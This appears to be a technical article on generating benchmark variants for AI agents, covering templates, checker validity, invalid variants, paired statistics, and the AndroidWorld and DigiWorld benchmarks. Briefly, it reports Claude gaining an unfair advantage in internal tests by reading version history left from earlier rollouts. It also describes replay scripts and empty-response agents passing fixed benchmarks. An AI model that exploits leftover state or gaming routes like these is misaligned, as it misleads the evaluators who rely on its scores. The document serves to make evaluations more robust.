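# Generating Variants of AI Agent Benchmarks with Templates, Programs and Language Models

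## What a benchmark variant is and what has to stay fixed

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software. It calls tools, reads the results and picks a next step, repeating this until it stops. The software that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop is called the scaffold. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are collections of tasks that each come with an automatic test of success. A benchmark usually contains each task in one fixed form, so a good score doesn't show whether the agent would still succeed if the request had different numbers or wording. To find out, researchers generate variants, which are changed versions of an existing task, called the base task, and have the same agent attempt both.

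Some small changes to a benchmark affect accuracy in practice. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Most models kept nearly all of their accuracy when tools failed at random or data arrived in a different format. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning lowered accuracy more, and the size of the drop depended heavily on the model. They recommend making benchmarks "generative and parameterized" so that experimenters can rename fields, reorder responses or inject faults.

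### The parts of a task

Suppose a payment app holds $120, its contact list has one Alice, and its payment log is empty. An agent gets the instruction "Send $50 to Alice". The environment is the app with its starting balance, contacts and log. After the agent finishes, a success checker, here a short program, tests whether the log shows one new $50 payment to Alice and the balance is $70. A rollout is one complete attempt by the agent.

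The agent's own account of what it did does not affect the verdict. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent that says it has booked a flight is judged by whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide also advises against prescribing the steps, because agents regularly find valid routes the designers had not considered. An agent may open Alice's contact card or search for her name, and the payment checker accepts either. Other benchmarks do inspect the steps. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests checkers themselves, draws on tasks whose checkers examine tool calls, the resulting state or, for coding tasks, a proposed change to software.

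The balance test catches an agent that pays Alice and then also moves money elsewhere. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that any checker that compares states cover the parts of the environment that the task should leave alone, as well as the part it should change.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) defines a task as four items (*d*, *S*₀, *T*, *v*): a description *d*, an initial state *S*₀, a set of tools *T*, and a verifier *v* that takes the initial and final states and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. A variant changes *d*, *S*₀ or *T*. The central difficulty is that *v* was written for the original description and initial state, so it may return the wrong result for the variant.

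### Three ways to make a variant

The most orderly method is the task template, an instruction with blanks, such as "Send [amount] to [contact]". A program fills in these blanks, or parameters, often with random values. Anyone can reproduce a variant by reusing the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. If the amount changes to $80, the log must show an $80 payment and the balance must be $40. The old checker would reject an agent that did everything correctly, which is a false fail. So a usable template has to compute the checker's expected values from the same parameters as the instruction. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks for command-line agents this way. Its generator turns one scenario into an instruction, a starting state, a set of checks and a reference solution, meaning a known sequence of actions that completes the task.

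A program can also leave the instruction alone and edit the environment. Adding a contact called Bob doesn't change the right answer, but adding a second Alice may leave "Send $50 to Alice" without a single correct reading. A careful agent would ask which Alice the user means, and would fail if the benchmark has no simulated user to reply. If the checker compares account numbers, an agent that guesses passes or fails by luck. If the checker compares only first names, it accepts a payment to the wrong Alice, which is a false pass. Whether the task is ambiguous also depends on the rest of the environment. If the log contains a year of monthly payments to one of the two Alices, most people would consider the task clear. Lai and colleagues argue that *ClawForge* tasks need a reproducible, auditable starting state because a small change to it can turn an apparently equivalent task into a different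 problem.

In the third method, a language model rewrites the task. The checker can stay the same only if the rewrite keeps the original meaning. "Could you get $50 over to Alice?" keeps it, but "Sort out the $50 with Alice" does not, because it leaves unclear who pays whom.

Software testers have long used a version of this idea, called metamorphic testing. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it helps when nobody can say what a program's correct output is. The tester runs the program on related inputs and checks a relation between the outputs. Gupta applies this to agents by requiring that a reworded instruction lead to an equivalent end state, whatever route the agent takes. For the paraphrase, the relation is "the same end state as before". For the $80 variant, it is "a balance $30 lower than before", which someone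 has to write down.

Real systems mix the three methods. In *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026), a language model fills in templates for phone tasks and must also supply the starting data and the outputs the checker should expect. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) starts from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. One call to a language model proposes the variants of a task. Some variants keep the instruction and change the starting state, for instance by having another agent close the spreadsheet window first. Others put new values into the instruction and change the constants in the checker to match. A program then rejects proposals that break fixed rules, and people review the rest.

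### Invalid variants

That review is necessary because generators produce variants that no agent can fairly pass or fail. If the amount is filled in as $200, the payment is impossible because the app holds only $120. A program can also write a $50 payment to Alice into the log and set the balance to $70 before the agent begins. A checker that treats every payment in the log as new then passes an agent that does nothing and fails one that makes the requested payment. That checker was safe while the log started out empty. Both variants are invalid. The variant with a second Alice, which makes the instruction ambiguous, is also invalid if the checker accepts only one of the two.

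One could keep the $200 task by making refusal the correct response. The checker would then have to test that no money moved, so an agent that did nothing would pass again. This problem has occurred on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service that deliberately includes impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the benchmark's airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

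Two quick tests catch the most obvious faults. The checker should report failure on the starting state, before any agent has acted, and success after the reference solution has run. The pre-paid variant fails the first test and the $200 variant fails the second, so a generator can filter out both automatically. Neither test uses the instruction, so a reference solution that pays the original Alice will still pass when the contact list contains two Alices or when a paraphrase has garbled the instruction. A person or a model has to judge what the words mean in those cases. Anthropic's standard is that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt succeeded.

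Scores alone will not reveal the fault. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 command-line tasks that every agent had failed, and only 78 remained candidates for real, unsolved difficulty. The other 47 would have looked just as hard in a results table.

Invalid variants can make a change to the tasks seem harmful when it has no effect. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of the base tasks, and the change under study doesn't affect its performance. If 10% of the variants are unsolvable, the agent succeeds on 60% of the remaining 90%, and the measured rate is 0.9 × 60% = 54%. The experimenter then reports a 6-point drop that the change did not cause. In general, with success rate *p* and a share *q* of unsolvable variants spread evenly over easy and hard tasks, the false drop is *q* × *p*. On the same batch, an agent with a 90% success rate would lose 9 points and an agent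 with a 30% rate would lose only 3, so the better agent would appear more fragile.

Rabanser and colleagues divide the variant score by the base score. This removes that last distortion, since all three agents then have a ratio of 0.9, but it does not remove the false drop. Variants that are already solved raise the score instead. If they made up 10% of the variants and the agent passed them all, a score of 60% would become 64%. Rabanser and colleagues cap their ratio at 1, so it would not reveal this false gain.

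### Four yardsticks

Systems for generating variants make different trade-offs, and four questions bring them out.

Generation effort is the authors' time, model calls, machine time and human review needed to produce one more variant. A template takes a good deal of work to set up, but each variant then requires almost nothing more. A language model needs little preparation, but every rewrite requires a model call and some form of checking.

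Diversity is how much the variants differ from one another, and the number of variants is a poor measure of it. The payment template yields 120 solvable whole-dollar amounts, but they all require the same few taps. The structure of the situation matters more. Lai and colleagues generated 362 tasks from 17 scenarios and tested seven models on them. Every model passed at least 95% of the tasks about avoiding duplicate entries, but none passed more than 34% of those about repairing incorrect entries. The researchers would have learned very little from new names and dates within the first group.

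The third yardstick is control of perturbation strength, or how precisely the experimenter can set the size of the change. Size can refer to the edit or to its effect on success, and a small edit can have a large effect while a large edit has none. Turning $50 into $500 adds one character and makes the payment impossible, while a paraphrase may replace every word without affecting success. Gupta grades edits to the instruction by ε, the sum of weights for the kinds of edit applied. Success fell from 96.9% with no edits to 88.1% at ε = 0.2, on only 20 base tasks. But the paper places reordered constraints at level 0.2 in its definitions and at 0.1 in its experiments, so ε works better as a label for a set of edits than as a measurement.

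Finally, the checker has to stay correct, and this often determines which kinds of variant are possible. Of the 332 OSWorld tasks that Suh and colleagues considered usable, all allowed a changed starting state, but only 93 allowed new values in the instruction. The main obstacle was that the checker in 161 of the other 239 tasks compares the agent's output with a stored reference file, and the researchers had no way to produce a new file to match new values. A faulty checker can also make scores too low. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where one of the faults was a checker that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. Researchers can test a checker directly by giving it results they already know to be right or wrong.

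### Comparing a base task with its variant

Even when a variant is valid, comparing it with its base task is fair only if the model, the scaffold, the step limit and every part of the environment that the variant does not deliberately change stay fixed. In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) liken comparing models, which requires a fixed scaffold and environment, to testing wings in a wind tunnel, where air density, temperature and flow speed are fixed so that only the wing shape differs between runs. Each rollout also needs a clean start. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier rollouts.

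Even then, the same agent on the same task does not always get the same result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of software repairs. In one case, the setting for random word choice was zero, which in theory makes a model repeat itself exactly, but two runs matched only for their first 93 tokens (the word fragments a model writes in). One run then searched a single file, inserted its code in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded. Totals can hide how common such reversals are. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), three runs of an identical setup scored 30, 30 and 31 out of 51, yet 20 of the 51 tasks changed outcome between runs.

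One rollout of each version is weak evidence of whether the versions differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent completes the payment task 60% of the time and a harmless paraphrase of it also 60% of the time. It will pass the base task and fail the paraphrase in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of such experiments, and do the reverse in another 24%. If the paraphrase instead cut success to 50%, the agent would pass the base task and fail the paraphrase in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of experiments, which is too close to 24% to distinguish from a single pair of rollouts.

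The remedy is to use many base tasks, compare each with its own variant, and repeat the rollouts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses exam scores to explain why pairing helps. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may just have been easier. If both took the same exam, the ten-point gap is better evidence that one student is stronger. A base task and its variant are nearly the same exam, so Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) keep them as matched pairs in *AgentPerturb*.

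A hypothetical example shows how much it helps to compare each task with its own variant. An agent completes half of 100 base tasks 95% of the time and the other half 25% of the time, and the change made to create the variants has no effect. If the experimenter compares these tasks with variants of 100 unrelated tasks from the same mix, with one rollout each, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a gap due to chance alone) is 6.9 points. Pairing each task with its own variant reduces it to 4.8. With five rollouts on each side, the standard error is 2.2 points with pairing and 5.4 without, because extra rollouts don't remove chance differences in difficulty between the two sets of tasks. A gap needs to be about twice the standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the paired design with five rollouts can detect a drop of a little over 4 points.

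On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest reliable difference between two typical models is 11 points without pairing or averaging, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both. These figures compare two models on the same question, so the exact numbers may not carry over to one model on two versions of a task. Small differences still take many runs to detect in either case. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that each agent needs about nine runs of their whole 500-task benchmark to detect a 2-point difference, and 36 runs to detect a 1-point difference.

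None of this helps with invalid variants. If a tenth of them are unsolvable, more rollouts only make the experimenter surer of the 54%.

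## AndroidWorld: task templates checked against device state

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) is an early, large benchmark built from task templates for real phone software. It has 116 templates for 20 Android apps, including a calendar, a notes app, an expense tracker and the phone's own settings. A random seed sets the values that go into each template, so one template can produce practically unlimited variants. An older benchmark, MiniWoB++, already offered this, but on small artificial web pages.

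The agent scores in the 2024 paper are out of date, but its method for keeping the checkers correct while the values change has lasted better. The paper's best agent, M3A, ran on GPT-4 Turbo and completed 30.6% of the tasks, while human testers completed 80%. Less than two years later, *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reported a score of 100%.

### One task from start to finish

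One template asks the agent to create an event in the Simple Calendar Pro app, with blanks for the date, hour, title, description and length. Before a rollout, a program uses the random seed to draw a value for each blank, for example October 20, 2023, at 14h, "Budget review", 30 minutes. The program stores the values in one object, `event`, and writes them into the instruction.

Next it prepares the emulator, software that imitates a Pixel 6 phone on an ordinary computer. Every app has a fixed version, and the clock always starts at 15:34 UTC on October 15, 2023. The fixed start time determines which date the checker uses when other calendar templates contain "tomorrow" or a weekday. Each task also has its own setup code. If the task is to delete all of one day's events, this code adds those events to the calendar, along with "noise" events that the agent should leave alone.

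The agent then reads the instruction and taps, types and swipes much as a person would. It has at most 34 steps for the calendar task. Rawles and colleagues typically set the limit at twice the number of steps human annotators needed.

When the agent stops, the success checker runs `event_exists(event)`, which searches the calendar app's database for a matching entry. The function receives the same `event` object that filled in the instruction, so a new date or title changes both the instruction and the check. This avoids the false fail in the payment example. Teardown code then cleans up for the next task. For example, the published code for the text-message task empties the message database before and after the rollout.

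Another 25 templates ask a question, such as which events the user has on a given date. Random noise is a bigger risk here, because an extra event on that date would change the right answer. The task definition therefore includes exclusion conditions that stop the generator from placing a noise event on that date. The program then works out the expected answer from the starting state by counting entries, adding up values or copying a single value.

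### Why the checker reads stored data

The database entry has the same fields whatever the event's values are and wherever the agent finishes. A checker that instead looked for the words "Budget review" in the calendar's month view on the final screen might miss a correctly saved event if the title were too long to fit, if the event fell in another month, or if the agent returned to the home screen after saving. Other values could make the check fail in other ways.

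Checkers that read stored data can also be reused across apps. One function that tests whether a file exists serves the notes app, the file manager and the media player. Many Android apps store their data in the same database format, SQLite, so they can share functions that look for new or deleted rows. Seven templates still need a check of the screen. One asks the agent to fill in a new contact without saving it, which presumably leaves nothing useful in storage.

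A model can also judge screenshots, but it introduces errors of its own. In *MobileGym*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) had a model judge 118 attempts on a real phone, then reviewed the attempts by hand. The model misjudged 12 (10.2%), and a second model also misjudged 12, though not all the same ones.

Programs that read the device state also make mistakes. *MAPLE* (2026) discusses 13 problem cases in AndroidWorld and reports that the benchmark's checkers sometimes reject a valid alternative route or fail because of fragile parameter values. Failures caused by parameter values may appear on one seed but not on another.

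A state checker also misses anything it does not query, such as an unwanted message the agent sent along the way. MobileGym runs simulated apps in a browser, so it can compare the whole state before and after a rollout, which AndroidWorld does not do. Across nine agents, Wu and colleagues found unexpected changes in 4.7% to 14.5% of rollouts. More capable agents did not reliably cause fewer.

### What a valid template costs

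Rawles and colleagues write that parameterization takes "significantly more effort than randomly generating new task parameters". Drawing a random hour takes one line of code, but the checker has to be right for every hour the program might draw. An event that starts at 23h and lasts 90 minutes ends the following day, so a checker that compares end times has to handle a case that the author of a fixed task would never need to consider.

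Six volunteers with programming experience went through the AndroidWorld tasks during development, and their work led to more than 30 bug fixes. The team also had a language model draft definitions for the question tasks. The drafts had missing fields, made-up fields and vague instructions, so a person had to review each one. The team still found that editing a draft could be faster than writing a task from scratch.

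In the more recent MobileGym, one developer working with AI coding agents added 30 tasks in about eight hours, or 16 minutes per task, including the checker, automated tests and a complete run-through by hand. About a fifth of the tasks needed another round of revision. That time covers only the extension of a mature system, whose 28 simulated apps had taken about 60 person-days to build.

Running an agent on the variants soon takes longer than generating them. M3A needed 3.9 minutes per task on average, or 2.5 without screenshots. *Dyna-Mind* (2025), which trains agents on AndroidWorld, reports 15 to 20 minutes per rollout.

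### Do the drawn values affect success?

Rawles and colleagues ran M3A on the full set of tasks with three random seeds, and it scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. They call this variation significant. They had good reason to suspect that the seed affects the score, but these three results are weak evidence that it does.

If each of the 116 tasks independently had a 29% chance of success, the standard error of the total score would be √(0.29 × 0.71 / 116), or 4.2 points. The three scores have a standard deviation of 3.7 points, slightly less than expected from chance alone. The best and worst seeds differ by eight tasks.

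The coin-flip model somewhat overstates the noise, because the tasks are not equally hard. Suppose the agent completes a fifth of them 95% of the time and the rest 12.5% of the time, which still averages 29%. The standard error of a run's score is then 2.9 points, and three runs would still differ by chance at least as much as the observed ones about one time in five. The paper doesn't report repeated runs of the full set on a single seed, which would have shown how much the score varies when the values stay the same. A run on a different emulated phone with an older version of Android scored 28.4%, well within the same range.

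In a second, more informative experiment, the team ran M3A 20 times on each of five templates with one fixed set of values, then 20 times with different values. Success differed significantly on two templates, adding an expense and editing a note. The agent never completed either task with the fixed values but succeeded fairly often with varied ones. Repeating the same values did not always give the same result, even with randomness in word choice set to zero.

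The expense template has a blank for the category, and the app displays the categories in a row that scrolls sideways. The agent could select "Housing" and "Social", which are visible without scrolling, but it consistently failed on "Food" and "Other" because it never discovered that the row scrolls. In the note template, the seed determines whether the agent has to add text at the top, add it at the bottom or replace the existing text. Replacing text requires a long press, a selection and a deletion before any typing.

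The values clearly can matter, but the size of the measured effect depends on which ones happened to be drawn, because the fixed condition tested only one draw per template. If that draw had been "Housing", the fixed condition might have looked easier. The values may also have mattered in the three templates without a significant difference. With 20 rollouts per condition and a success rate near 50%, a gap has to be about 30 points to be distinguishable from chance.

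This makes perturbation strength hard to control, because an experimenter cannot tell from the seed number whether it will produce "Housing" or "Food". They can record the drawn values and compare success by category afterwards, but they have to know that the category matters.

### What later benchmarks added

Random values offer little protection against overfitting if developers tune an agent on the same variants used to score it. *WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) therefore reserves seeds 0 to 9 for evaluation and leaves the rest for tuning. Its tasks take place in ServiceNow, a business platform for support tickets, orders and staff records. Each of its 341 workflows appears both as a list of explicit steps and as a ticket that refers the agent to the company's knowledge base for instructions. This gives 682 tasks, each with thousands of valid configurations.

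This is only a convention, since anyone can generate the evaluation variants. Boisvert and colleagues recommend tuning on other benchmarks where possible and list a hidden test set as future work. *DiscoveryWorld* (2024), by Jansen, Côté and colleagues, also fixes its official seeds, mainly to limit the cost of evaluation. Its simulator of scientific problems can produce many variants from its 24 templates, but the benchmark uses only seeds 0 to 4, which gives 120 tasks.

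WorkArena++ also reduces the work of writing long tasks. Each simple task has a checker and a reference solution, which is a script that operates the browser. WorkArena++ combines these into longer workflows. To set up a new employee, for example, the agent has to create an account, order a laptop and assign it to that person. A researcher can run the combined script on any seed to see whether the variant is solvable. However, a fault in one simple task's checker can affect every workflow that includes the task.

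MobileGym uses different templates for training and testing, not just different seeds. Of its 416 templates, 256 are for testing and 160 for training. Variants of a template can differ in the instruction's wording, the values that fill it and the apps' starting data. This gives more than 27,000 distinct variants, about 65 per template, not counting templates whose values come from a continuous range. The generator can also draw values from the simulated phone's current state, so a task to message a contact can name one who exists. This avoids a common source of invalid variants.

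MobileGym also adds a form for answers. The agent has to open an app called AnswerSheet and enter its answer in a field with a fixed type, such as a number, a date or a choice from a list. The checker can then compare numbers with a tolerance. A program that compares text may reject "about 34 Celsius" when the right answer is 34 degrees, or accept a rambling reply that happens to mention 34.

The form also changes the task slightly, because the score now depends partly on skill at filling in forms. An agent that enters "34°C" in the number field fails, even though it found the right temperature. Wu and colleagues reasonably count this as a failure to follow the format, since a hint in the field states what to enter, and they allow 15 extra steps for filling in the form.

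*ClawForge*, the command-line benchmark by Lai and colleagues, extends the idea of the shared `event` object to the entire task. Its generator fills in a scenario specification with details such as the city, recipient and due date, then builds every part of the task from that specification. It produces the reference commands by running the intended workflow on the starting state. In one task, a Berlin software release already has an item on the task board and a set of notes, but no review meeting in the calendar. The agent has to schedule the meeting and write a handoff file without creating a second board item.

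One check for this task requires a new file with "handoff" somewhere in its path, and another requires at least one new calendar event. These checks work for any city because they don't mention the city. But as printed, the calendar check doesn't test the date or title, so a meeting on the wrong day would wrongly pass unless another check covers those. `event_exists(event)` is stricter, but it depends on the generator getting every value right.

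### Many variants, few procedures

As with the payment template, new values rarely change the procedure. An agent would create nearly any calendar event by opening the app, adding an event, filling in the fields and saving. Rawles and colleagues correctly advertise millions of unique goals and conditions, but those goals come from 116 templates, many of which resemble each other.

In the published task list, four templates have exactly the same instruction to delete a list of recipes. They differ in how many recipes are on the list and whether there are other recipes the agent must leave alone. Three more share an instruction to remove duplicate recipes. In 39 of the 116 templates, the instruction has no blank. Some of these still vary because the program changes the stored notes or expenses, but 12 only concern WiFi, Bluetooth or screen brightness. Those 12 consist of six settings that each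 appear twice. The second version of each has "Verify" in its name and apparently starts with the setting already correct, so the agent only has to confirm it.

Running more seeds cannot make up for a shortage of templates. In the hypothetical mix above, with a fifth of the tasks easy and the rest hard, repeated runs with new values would eventually remove the 2.9 points of random variation. But if the aim is to estimate success on phone tasks in general, the choice of 116 templates adds a standard error of 3.1 points, which remains however many variants of each are run. The real figure is probably higher. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, point out that tasks in the same app share menus and screens, so success on them is correlated. Confidence intervals that treat every task as independent are therefore too narrow.

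Researchers who train agents on AndroidWorld have started to account for this. *Dyna-Mind* expanded 81 of the templates into 1,946 training tasks. It then tested the agent on 128 new variants of those templates and, separately, on 128 variants of the other 35. According to *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026), the AndroidWorld-Generalization benchmark separates new variants, new templates and new apps.

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) applied templates from AndroidWorld to other apps of the same kind, and average success across 13 agents fell from 46.0% on the original apps to 32.7% on the new ones. Developers had tuned several of the agents on AndroidWorld's templates, but success fell by a similar amount, from 45.2% to 31.4%, on templates written for the new study. Familiarity with the wording or the tasks is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. The agents may know the original apps better, or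 the new apps may be harder to use, and these averages don't separate the two. In either case, changing only the dates and titles in Simple Calendar Pro tasks would not have revealed the drop.

D'Oro and colleagues rate AndroidWorld's variation as only partial for a similar reason. Their own benchmark, DigiWorld, also varies the apps' appearance and stored data independently.

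## DigiWorld: combining independent sources of variation

DigiWorld, which D'Oro and colleagues released in May 2026 while at Meta, can vary a phone task along four axes: the values in the instruction, the data stored in the app, the app's appearance, and the screen where the agent starts. An experimenter can vary any one axis and hold the other three fixed. By contrast, D'Oro and colleagues count AndroidWorld's random values as a single axis.

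This requires full control of the apps, so the team wrote 15 Android apps by hand, including an email client, a bank, an auction site, a music player and a smart-home controller. Each app keeps its records in a local database and its current screen in a separate file, and a theming system sets its colors, fonts and layout density. A program can replace any of these without editing the others. The benchmark has 387 task templates, which the team calls scenarios. In 237 of them the agent has to change something, and in the other 150 it has to find an answer.

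### How the axes multiply

In DigiWorld's payment app, the template "Send [amount] to [recipient]" can become "Send $50 to Alice". The benchmark has over 4,300 such concrete requests, about 11 per template. Each app also has about ten data profiles (complete databases with different owners, contacts and histories), ten visual themes and ten starting screens. One template therefore has about 11 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 11,000 possible variants, and the whole benchmark has about 4.3 million. Over 3.2 million remain after automatic checks, but the 4.3 million figure relies on rounded counts per app, so the difference only roughly indicates how many variants the checks reject.

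The number of variants grows much faster than the work of adding content. An app's ten profiles, ten themes and ten screens are 30 pieces of content, but they combine into 1,000 settings for every request. Adding an eleventh theme to each app would require designing 15 new themes and would add roughly 320,000 variants. In a conference talk about the benchmark, D'Oro suggested that coding agents could write new themes and requests, since every axis is a form of software.

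As with AndroidWorld, most of these variants share a procedure, since a new theme or starting screen changes few of the taps. The number of different procedures is closer to 387, and probably lower, because 83 of the templates combine simpler steps into longer tasks. Data profiles can change the procedure more, since an agent may have to scroll or search to find a name among 50 contacts but not among three.

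D'Oro and colleagues base the design on five principles, abbreviated as PRISM. The checker should read the app's internal data (privileged verification), and the apps should be realistic. A program should confirm that every variant is valid (integrity). The environment should run without outside services and reset exactly (sandboxing), and several aspects of it should vary independently (multifactorial variability). None of the ten earlier benchmarks they graded met all five principles, and none received full marks for integrity.

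DigiWorld's grade for realism seems lenient. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025), which lets researchers change the appearance and content of six simple apps, received only partial credit because its apps are purpose-built rather than copies of real products. DigiWorld's apps are also purpose-built, although they appear to have many more features.

### Rejecting broken combinations

Combining four axes can easily pair a request with an environment that doesn't suit it. For example, a request may be to pay $200 from a wallet that holds $120, or a planted message may come from a contact who isn't in the loaded database. To prevent this, DigiWorld applies three filters, for coherence, feasibility and triviality, before any agent runs.

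The coherence filter handles records that a task has to plant in the app, such as an email that needs a reply. Each profile has different senders and rooms, so the task author writes a placeholder such as `first_room_id`, and a program replaces it with a real room from the loaded database. Other placeholders stand for the current user's email address, a time halfway through the transaction history, or an amount safely below the wallet balance. The same lookup gives the success checker facts such as an account number. If a task asks for the most recent transaction, the right answer differs between profiles, and the checker takes it from the loaded profile's database.

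Feasibility means that the task is possible on the chosen profile. Authors can declare four types of constraint:

| Constraint | What the profile must have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| EntityExists | At least a given number of records | One account for the current user |
| DataVolume | At least a given number of records that meet several conditions | Two completed transactions |
| Balance | A high enough number, which can depend on the request | A wallet balance at least as large as the payment |
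| MaxCount | No more than a given number of records | Fewer than three saved addresses, so there is room for another |

The program tests every request against every profile and lists the compatible ones. The Balance constraint would catch the impossible $200 payment. Authors may forget to declare a constraint, so the program also derives some from the placeholders. For example, if the planted data contains `first_room_id`, the profile must have at least one room.

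The triviality filter runs the success checker on the starting state of each compatible profile and excludes any profile that already passes. This would remove the pre-paid variant.

These filters need relatively few checks because they compare requests with data profiles. About 43,000 pairs (4,300 requests × 10 profiles) cover millions of variants, since visual changes such as a dark theme don't affect data such as a wallet balance. The starting screen, however, can make a task trivial. An agent asked to open the contacts list might already be there, and the published description of the triviality filter covers only data profiles, so it is unclear whether DigiWorld excludes this case.

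None of the four constraint types, as described, would reject a profile with two Alices. The feasibility filter relies on conditions that someone declared or that a placeholder implied. It doesn't run a reference solution, which some other systems require before admitting a variant. If a theme hid the button that confirms a payment, the affected variants could pass all three filters and still be impossible to complete.

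### A script that never looks at the screen

To see what a fixed environment allows, D'Oro and colleagues ran a strong model on DigiWorld, OSWorld (desktop tasks) and MobileWorld (phone tasks). Every task in OSWorld and MobileWorld has one fixed starting state. For each benchmark, they saved the actions from one successful rollout of each task and wrote a script of about one megabyte that repeats those taps, clicks and keystrokes without looking at the screen.

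| Benchmark | Source model | Replay script |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | 45.7% | 6.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the source model for MobileWorld, and Claude Opus 4.6 for the other two. The MobileWorld scores cover only 96 of its 201 tasks, because the rest needed outside services, ran unreliably on the team's machines or belonged to an app with a broken component. The script leads by about eight tasks out of 96 on MobileWorld, but by only about two out of 369 on OSWorld, which is effectively a tie.

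A script can succeed more often than the model it copies because it replays one of the model's successful attempts. Suppose the model completes a task with probability *p* = 0.3, and the researchers run it *k* = 5 times. All five rollouts fail with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.168, so there is an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. If the environment always starts in the same state and responds identically to the same actions, replaying a successful rollout will work every time. The script's expected success rate is therefore 83%, compared with 30% for the model.

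In general, the rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, averaged over the tasks. This is also the formula for pass@*k*, a common metric that counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. As *k* grows, the script's success rate approaches 100% on every task that the model has any chance of completing.

D'Oro and colleagues do not state how many rollouts supplied their recordings, but other data suggest how large the gap can become. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on only about 36%. A blind script made from those rollouts should score close to 78%, though it might score slightly lower because OSWorld isn't perfectly repeatable. For instance, eight tasks depend on Google Drive, according to the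 *OSWorld* website.

D'Oro and colleagues conclude that pass@*k* is the wrong metric for agents that operate apps. It was designed for code generation, where a programmer can run five candidate programs, keep one that works and discard the rest. If an agent sends $50 to the wrong Alice on its first attempt, succeeding on a later attempt doesn't undo the payment.

They also write that fixed benchmarks largely measure whether an agent knows the right sequence of actions. The experiment doesn't fully support this claim, because the source model had to find those sequences by reading the screen before the script could replay them. It does show that the score can't distinguish an agent that works out a task from one that has seen the answer, perhaps because its training data included successful rollouts.

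Researchers who train agents on Atari games met this problem about a decade earlier. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) discusses the Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good sequence of actions and then repeats it. The Brute had beaten the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 games. The researchers changed the environment so that, a quarter of the time, it repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's score on Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while the score of DQN, a method that learns to respond to the screen, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

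The Atari researchers considered random starting states a weaker defense, because the game is deterministic after the start and methods like the Brute still do well. DigiWorld could have the same weakness. Its replay script had one recording per task, and would presumably score higher with a recording for each starting screen and a way to recognize the screen.

### Replay as a test of diversity

The script can succeed only with a recording, and the source model should supply one for at least 45.7% of the DigiWorld tasks. The recordings therefore worked on other variants in at most about 6.9 / 45.7 = 15% of cases. Those that worked were for simple navigation, such as logging out, where the right button is always in the same place. Anyone who generates variants can run the same test on them.

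If replay succeeds nearly every time, the variants differ too little. A low replay score is much weaker evidence that they differ enough, because superficial changes can make a recording fail. A recording of AndroidWorld's calendar task would type the old title and fail on almost any new seed, even though the procedure is the same. A different starting screen alone would probably break most recordings. Replaying them with one axis varied at a time would show which axis causes the failures, but D'Oro and colleagues report only the combined result.

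### Changing one axis at a time

For agents that do look at the screen, the team measured the effect of each axis with matched pairs of variants that differ only on that axis. For example, two variants might have the same $50 request, data profile and starting screen, but one has a light theme and the other a dark one. If an agent completes the light variant in 14 of 20 rollouts and the dark variant in 11 of 20, the difference is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. The mean absolute difference for an axis is the average of these differences over all its pairs, ignoring their signs.

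DigiWorld tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 in April 2026, and the averages ranged from 0.09 to 0.21. Claude's averages were 0.186 for the values in the request, 0.171 for the data profile, 0.161 for the theme and 0.144 for the starting screen. The averages varied more between apps than between axes. Claude's average for themes was 0.051 in one of the shopping apps and 0.308 in the video app.

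Matched pairs give the experimenter good control over the kind of perturbation but little control over its strength. There is no scale for comparing the strength of a dark theme with that of a denser layout, and a new data profile changes the owner, the contacts and the history all at once.

### How much of the difference is chance?

The mean absolute difference would be above zero even if themes had no effect, because two sets of rollouts rarely have the same success rate. Suppose an agent completes a task 40% of the time under every theme. With 20 rollouts per theme, the mean absolute difference between two themes would be about 0.12. It would be 0.30 with three rollouts and 0.48 with one.

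It is unclear how many rollouts the reported averages are based on. The main text of the DigiWorld paper gives 20 per sampled variant, but the cost estimate allows for only 20 per template, which would be one per variant if they were spread over 20 variants. An appendix uses three per variant.

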